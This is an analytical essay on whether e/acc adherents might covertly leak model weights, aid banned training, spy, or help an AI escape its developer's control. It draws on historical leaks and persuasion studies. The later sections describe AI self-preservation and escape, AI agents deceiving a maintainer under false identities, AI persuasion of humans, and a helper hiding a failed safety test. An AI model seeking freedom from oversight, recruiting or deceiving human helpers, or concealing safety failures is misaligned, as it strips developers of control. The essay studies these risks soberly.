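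The campaign included at least one secret breach. In September 1994 someone anonymously posted the workings of RC4, a cipher that RSA Data Security had kept as a trade secret, to the Cypherpunks mailing list, where many of the activists met. Nobody has publicly identified the person or established a motive. This was one leak, and the best-known campaigners did not need to leak secrets themselves.

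The encryption dispute suggests that technologists who believe a restriction is wrong will mostly defy it in public, look for loopholes and sue, though they may also leak information. The dispute produced no known equivalent of the Cambridge spies, even though its activists were at least as hostile to government as e/acc's adherents are and faced real penalties for export. This is only one case, though, and the programmers were winning for much of the decade. If the courts and Congress had turned them all down, some might have gone further. The law also let them write and use strong encryption domestically, whereas a pause on AI training would not leave developers a similar freedom.

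One person could write PGP and copy it onto a floppy disk. Training a leading AI model takes a vast data centre with hundreds of staff and a power supply that is hard to hide, so nobody could defeat a ban on training by uploading a file. Trained weights, however, are a file. If the government banned their publication, adherents could copy the encryption campaign almost exactly, though the weights would be much too long to print as a book.

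### When allies ask for illegal favours

Political allies reduce a movement's need for secrecy, but they can also create new reasons for it. An official who cannot get what he wants through Congress may ask sympathisers outside government to help him achieve it secretly.

In the Iran–Contra affair, political allies took secret risks for a shared cause. In 1984 Congress barred American intelligence agencies from funding the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. President Reagan supported the rebels, and members of his National Security Council staff kept them supplied in secret. Oliver North, a Marine officer on that staff, raised money from private donors and foreign governments, and diverted some of the profits from secret arms sales to Iran. His recruits included retired officers and businessmen, several of whom believed in the cause. An independent prosecutor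 later brought criminal charges against 14 people. North's convictions were overturned on appeal, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six others.

The Contras' supporters worked in secret because they had an ally in the White House but Congress had banned military aid to the Contras. E/acc could end up in the same position if Congress limited AI training while officials who opposed the limit still ran the agencies that enforced it. A government official might then tell an adherent inside a laboratory that a little help would serve the country. The request would come from an ally and would not look like treason.

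A possible pardon would make the offer more tempting. Trump has pardoned Ross Ulbricht and Anthony Levandowski. The imaginary engineer with shares stood to lose $8.0 million if caught. A pardon before his sentence began would cut that loss by $3.6 million, by sparing him four years in prison and the pay lost during them. He would still lose his shares and much of his later earnings, and have to pay his lawyers. A president also cannot pardon state crimes, so California and New York, where many of the laboratories' employees work, could still prosecute some of the same acts.

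The midterms made such favours riskier for both sides. Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would need "to plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" that Democrats would be printing, as Miller and colleagues reported. Congressional investigators can demand emails and testimony from private citizens as well as officials, and congressional hearings made North's network famous. There is no public evidence that anyone in the administration has asked an adherent for an illegal favour. Officials who want faster AI development have so far had little reason to ask, because there is no federal limit on training to get around.

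## Which secret requests an adherent might accept

No public record shows anyone asking an adherent of effective accelerationism for an illegal favour, so judging which favours they might grant requires hypothetical cases. The hypothetical adherent here is an engineer at a leading AI company who sincerely believes what the movement's founders wrote. He has access to valuable secrets, enough money and no quarrel with his employer, so only belief is likely to move him. In four cases, someone asks him to publish a closed model's weights, to help with training that a law has banned, to pass secrets to one government, or to help an AI system that asks to be free of its developer's control.

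For each request, the adherent has to decide whether he wants the result, minds the secrecy and trusts whoever is asking. He then has to decide whether to go ahead if he would probably go to prison. The answers in the table are judgements, explained below.

| Request | Wants the result? | Accepts the secrecy? | Trusts the asker? | Acts if prison is likely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish closed weights | Probably | Yes, for a single act | Hardly matters | Rarely |
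| Help with banned training | Yes | With doubts | Friends or a company, perhaps | Rarely, unless the ban is worldwide |
| Pass secrets to one government | Mostly no | No | No, with a possible exception for his own | Almost never |
| Help an AI get free | Only if he is a posthumanist, and often not then | No | Only if he believes the AI means it | Almost never, but hardest to predict |

Most of the evidence comes from Guillaume Verdon, who has said more than any other adherent about open models, governments and the future of machines. An engineer can use the label without agreeing with him, and could accept different requests.

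### Publishing a closed model's weights

Verdon has wanted powerful open models for years. In 2023 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that they should trail the leading closed models only slightly, so that no company could dominate the market. In mid-2026 he said on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, that the greatest danger was a large gap in AI power, because a company or country far ahead of the rest could predict and control them. He called open source an imperfect way to close the gap.

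An adherent who shares the founders' trust in markets could object to leaking a model. If every laboratory expected its staff to give its models away, investors would have less reason to fund new ones. An engineer who cares most about speed might refuse, while one who cares most about preventing concentrated power might agree. The founders wanted both speed and dispersed power but never explained which should come first.

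Secrecy would trouble the adherent less here than in the other cases, because everyone would share the result and only his name would stay hidden. Verdon hid his own name while he worked at Google, and told Manifold that he chose "Beff Jezos" partly so that people would associate the account with Amazon. But he also kept Google's secrets, and said in the same interview that years after leaving he still could not talk about some of his projects there.

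The likelihood of prison would matter much more to the engineer than who asked for the leak, since the asker would get nothing that the public did not. The engineer could resign and work on open models lawfully, as Verdon recommends when he urges people to contribute to open source and join "alternative labs". A few might leak anyway, because leaking is quick and its effect would be permanent.

### The LLaMA leak

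Meta lost control of its LLaMA language models in this way in 2023. That February it announced four models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files had already spread, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller models on laptops. In June two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to question how carefully Meta had released the models. Nobody has publicly identified the person who posted the link.

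That person probably risked much less than the imagined engineer would. Meta had already sent the weights to outside researchers, so the leaker may only have broken the terms of a licence. The leaker's motive is also unknown. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral leaked too. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic" employee of a customer and did not publicly threaten to sue. The two leaks show that people will pass on weights when the danger is small, but they are not evidence of what anyone would do when prison is likely.

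Lawful releases have since removed much of the motive. In July 2023 Meta let anyone download the next version, Llama 2, and allowed most companies to use it commercially. The leak may have encouraged this, but Meta had published the weights of other language models in 2022 and may already have been heading that way. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of strong models in China, and OpenAI released two open-weights models in August 2025. Some licences have conditions. According to The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the AI Race*, open-source AI has no universally accepted definition, and Meta's licence for Llama 4 has special terms for companies with more than 700 million users. That limit affects a few giant companies and hardly anyone e/acc wants to help.

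Adherents and their allies can also campaign for open models. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 283*, Brian Chau says he started the advocacy group Alliance for the Future when people feared that President Biden's executive order on AI would damage open source. Investors at a16z have published a case for American leadership in open-source AI.

The motive to leak remains, though. David Siegel, a co-founder of the investment firm Two Sigma, wrote in Fortune (2026) that the most advanced models are completely closed and that there are few viable open alternatives. Verdon judges open models by how far they trail the leaders, so an adherent could be dissatisfied even while open models improve every month. If open models fell years behind, or a government banned them, more adherents would be tempted to leak.

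### Helping with banned training

Congress has not limited how fast companies may train more powerful models. Suppose it banned training runs above a certain size, and a group asked the engineer to help with one in secret. He would almost certainly want the result. Verdon told Manifold that he once wanted no central control but now accepts that some balance is needed, perhaps a single simple setting like the Federal Reserve's interest rate. For now, Verdon thinks no regulation is best.

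His most dramatic remark was about a world government that controlled the only powerful AI and used it to manufacture public consent. He said he would "rather die" than let that happen, then added that he might move to Mars with Elon Musk. This is weak evidence that he would be willing to break an ordinary law, because he was describing a tyranny and the other response he mentioned was leaving.

He also wants a "Second Amendment" for computing power, modelled on the American right to bear arms, so that no government can monopolise AI. The idea appears in the title of his 2024 interview with Reason. Gun owners' response to a 2013 New York law is a useful comparison. The law required owners of certain semi-automatic rifles to register them, and by 2015 they had registered about 44,000, though a gun industry estimate put the number in the state near a million. Even if that estimate was much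 too high, many owners who believed they had a right to their rifles quietly ignored the law. But they only had to keep a rifle they already owned, and few expected the police to look for it.

Secret training would be much harder to hide. If each member of a 50-person team had a 2 percent chance per year of confessing, boasting or getting caught, the chance of exposure within a year would be about 64 percent. With 200 people it would be 98 percent, so a sensible engineer would expect from the start to go to prison.

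The secrecy would also undermine the purpose. If a hidden project succeeded, its few members would control a system that nobody else had, which is the gap in power that Verdon fears. A consistent adherent would insist on publishing the result, which would reveal the crime.

An adherent would have an easier choice if only one country had banned the training, since he could move to another. Verdon left Canada because he thought it was going in the wrong direction. The founders' *Notes*, on the beff newsletter, have a footnote in favour of "network states", an archipelago of small jurisdictions that would compete for members and capital. People who admire that kind of competition have a reason to move to another country before they resort to deceiving a government.

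An adherent would be most likely to accept the risk under a worldwide ban, because he would have nowhere else to go. He might also persuade himself that everyone else was cheating. Asked on Manifold about a pause agreed between America and China, Verdon replied that "secretly they wouldn't pause", probably meaning the Chinese. Someone who believes that may see secret training at home as self-defence, particularly if a company or an official he already trusts makes the request.

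### Passing secrets to one government

Verdon's principles could give an adherent one reason to pass secrets to a government. If a large gap in AI power is the greatest danger, then helping a country that is behind would reduce that danger by narrowing the gap. Theodore Hall reasoned in much this way when he gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Verdon detests comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, because he thinks intelligence creates order and bombs only destroy, but he fears a monopoly on AI for much the same reason that Hall feared one on the bomb.

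The argument fails even if its aim is accepted, because publishing the secrets would narrow the gap for everyone without strengthening a particular state. Verdon told Manifold that governments were the last people he wanted in charge of AI, because badly run governments, unlike badly run companies, usually survive. He also predicted that large wars could result if each country had one extremely powerful AI, but that nobody would have a reason to fight on that scale if there were many smaller systems. An adherent who agreed with him would not want to give a second government what the first one had.

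China is the case people worry about most. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that America should not close its AI to keep it from geopolitical rivals, because its advantage lies in being open and adaptable. He could therefore accept Chinese engineers downloading a public American model and still think it wrong to hand a private one to Beijing. An engineer who spied for China would more likely be motivated by money, pressure or family ties than by anything in the *Notes*.

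The engineer would find it harder to refuse his own government. Verdon said on Manifold that he was "aligned with the current admin" on AI and was working towards American citizenship. If an official asked the engineer what his company was hiding from the state, he might see answering as patriotic, and he would expect more lenient treatment than a foreign spy would get. Yet Verdon also called for a "separation of AI and state" in 2023, because he feared that the government and the largest companies would form a cartel. An adherent who took that seriously would refuse to answer without a warrant.

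Spying for any government also means obeying a handler, which is hard to justify under effective accelerationism, and it carries heavier penalties than a single breach of contract. Few adherents would accept both for a result they had reason to dislike.

### Helping an AI that asks to be free

Some adherents might want an AI to be free of its developer, because the founders feel no special loyalty to biological life. They argued in the *Notes* that if every species had feared its evolutionary offshoots, human intelligence would never have emerged. In 2026 Verdon told Manifold that he wanted a morality that did not depend on what a mind is made of, and that debates about machine consciousness were becoming serious. He was interested in aligning machines with human wishes, and also in aligning "humans and our culture" with the persistence of machines. An adherent who took this literally could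 see it as a reason to help a machine that wanted to survive.

Yet Verdon doubts that present systems want this. He described them as machines that start up, read some notes, do a bit of work and shut down, with little or no interest in preserving themselves. He hopes that neither humans nor AIs will live as parasites on the other. A plea about pain should not move his strictest followers either, because he thinks physics cannot define suffering objectively. It would be more likely to move people who care about the welfare of animals or AI systems.

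Verdon's theory of safety also counts against releasing an AI from its developer's control. In 2023 he compared AI to wolves that people had bred into dogs. In his theory, customers pay for systems that do what they want, so companies keep running those and drop the rest. An AI outside its developer's control would not face that pressure. If it was also far more capable than its rivals, it would be the single dominant AI that he warns against.

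The engineer would also have trouble knowing what was asking him. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), Shanahan and Singler, a computer scientist and a scholar of religion, examined two long conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. In one, the model wrote a story about a thinly disguised AI assistant that "longs to engage with humans more freely" while its company watches. They found little argument or evidence for taking such claims of consciousness, or requests for help, at face value. They suggested thinking of the model as playing a character drawn partly from science fiction and religious writing.

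They also pointed out that the chatbots of early 2024 did nothing between replies, so a model's claim to "often think" about something could not have the meaning it would have coming from a person. They conceded that newer releases had changed this somewhat. As systems run longer and keep more memory, the engineer will find it harder to dismiss a request just because it doesn't come from a lasting process.

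An AI that someone talks to every day is much easier to picture, and so to make sacrifices for, than the unknown future intelligence that posthumanists have in mind. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, concluded that the company's chatbot LaMDA was a person. He arranged for it to talk to a lawyer, gave documents to a senator's office and published some of its conversations. Google dismissed him that July for breaking its confidentiality rules. He acted largely in the open and drew on his religious beliefs, not on e/acc. His case shows that an employee can breach a duty for the sake of an AI without belonging to any movement that favours machines.

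Some people who hope for a future AI have a lawful way to help it. Shanahan and Singler mention the aim of filling future training data with stories about the kind of AI people want, in the hope that, as Verdon's theory of optimism predicts, telling the stories will help make them true.

### How well AI persuades people

An AI might win over someone who had no wish to help it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), several of them at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tested how persuasive current systems are in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The table compares the average shift in their ratings with that of people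 who had chatted to an AI about something unrelated.

| Persuader | Extra shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The debaters included four world champions and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. As part of their coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to one of the human groups.

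The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect, whether or not the claims were true.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. So an AI can get people to act as well as to change their answers. But the money was a bonus they had just received, the cause was respectable and nobody had to keep a secret.

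The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect among respondents from the first three experiments had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. One conversation would therefore be a poor basis for years of secret service. But an engineer at an AI company might talk to such systems all day, and the study did not test the effects of repeated conversations or an established relationship.

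### Knowing helpers and deceived ones

Someone may help an AI knowingly or because he was deceived. A knowing helper understands that he is dealing with an AI and roughly what it wants, and chooses to help. A deceived helper thinks he is assisting a colleague or a customer, or knows he is talking to an AI but believes a false story about its purpose. Only a knowing helper could be performing covert service, because a deceived one has not accepted the risk of prison for the AI's cause.

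A report from August 2026 described AI agents that pressured a software maintainer under false identities. If the report is accurate, this was an attempt to get help by deception.

Knowing that the speaker is an AI may not protect people much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Their own participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. The correlation between the share of false claims and a participant's sense that the persuader had lied was only 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

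Deception also makes ideology less important. An AI that wanted knowing helpers would need people who were glad to see it free, and most adherents would not be. By deceiving people, it could use anyone with the right access, including those who fear it most. A cautious engineer might respond faster than an accelerationist to a false warning that a safety system had failed. So even if a dangerous AI did get human help, the helpers' views on e/acc might not explain why they helped.

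Some people would fall between these two descriptions, starting as deceived helpers and becoming knowing ones without ever making a clear decision. For example, a person might start by answering harmless questions, grow fond of the system, begin to suspect that it was misleading him, and carry on because he did not want to stop.

### Critics who expect e/acc to supply allies

Some critics think e/acc is a likely source of human allies for a dangerous AI. A system without a body may need people to give it access, money or protection, and people who do not care whether humanity stays in charge seem more likely to help. Shanahan and Singler quote the artist and theorist Simon O'Sullivan, who called Nick Land "a traitor" for siding with an inhuman intelligence "against his own kind". Land is not part of e/acc, but its founders borrowed from him. The researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural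 selection will favour AIs over humans and could lead to our extinction. A critic who accepts this can see anyone who speeds up the process as helping AIs against humans.

Lex Fridman put Hendrycks's argument to Verdon in 2023. Verdon replied that people decide which systems to run, so useful ones survive, and that machines alone might not defeat humans working with AI. In 2026 he also told Manifold that pessimists who dwell on hostile AI make it more likely, and that a faction eager to unplug machines and bomb data centres could provoke the war it feared. He said he was trying to avoid such a war.

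Verdon's reply depends on people keeping control of which systems run, and critics worry about an AI that takes that control away. Some of his other remarks support their suspicion. He expects some machines to become "completely unanchored from humans", and says he is at peace with every path the future might take. But accepting an outcome is different from breaking the law to bring it about, especially for someone who thinks nobody can prevent it. He also wants many competing systems with no single winner, so he too would oppose an AI that sought control over everyone.

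The critics are probably right that a committed posthumanist would be easier to persuade than most people, but there may be very few of them, and even fewer have access. An ordinary adherent is more likely to unintentionally help a dangerous AI by hiding a failed safety test that would have stopped its release.
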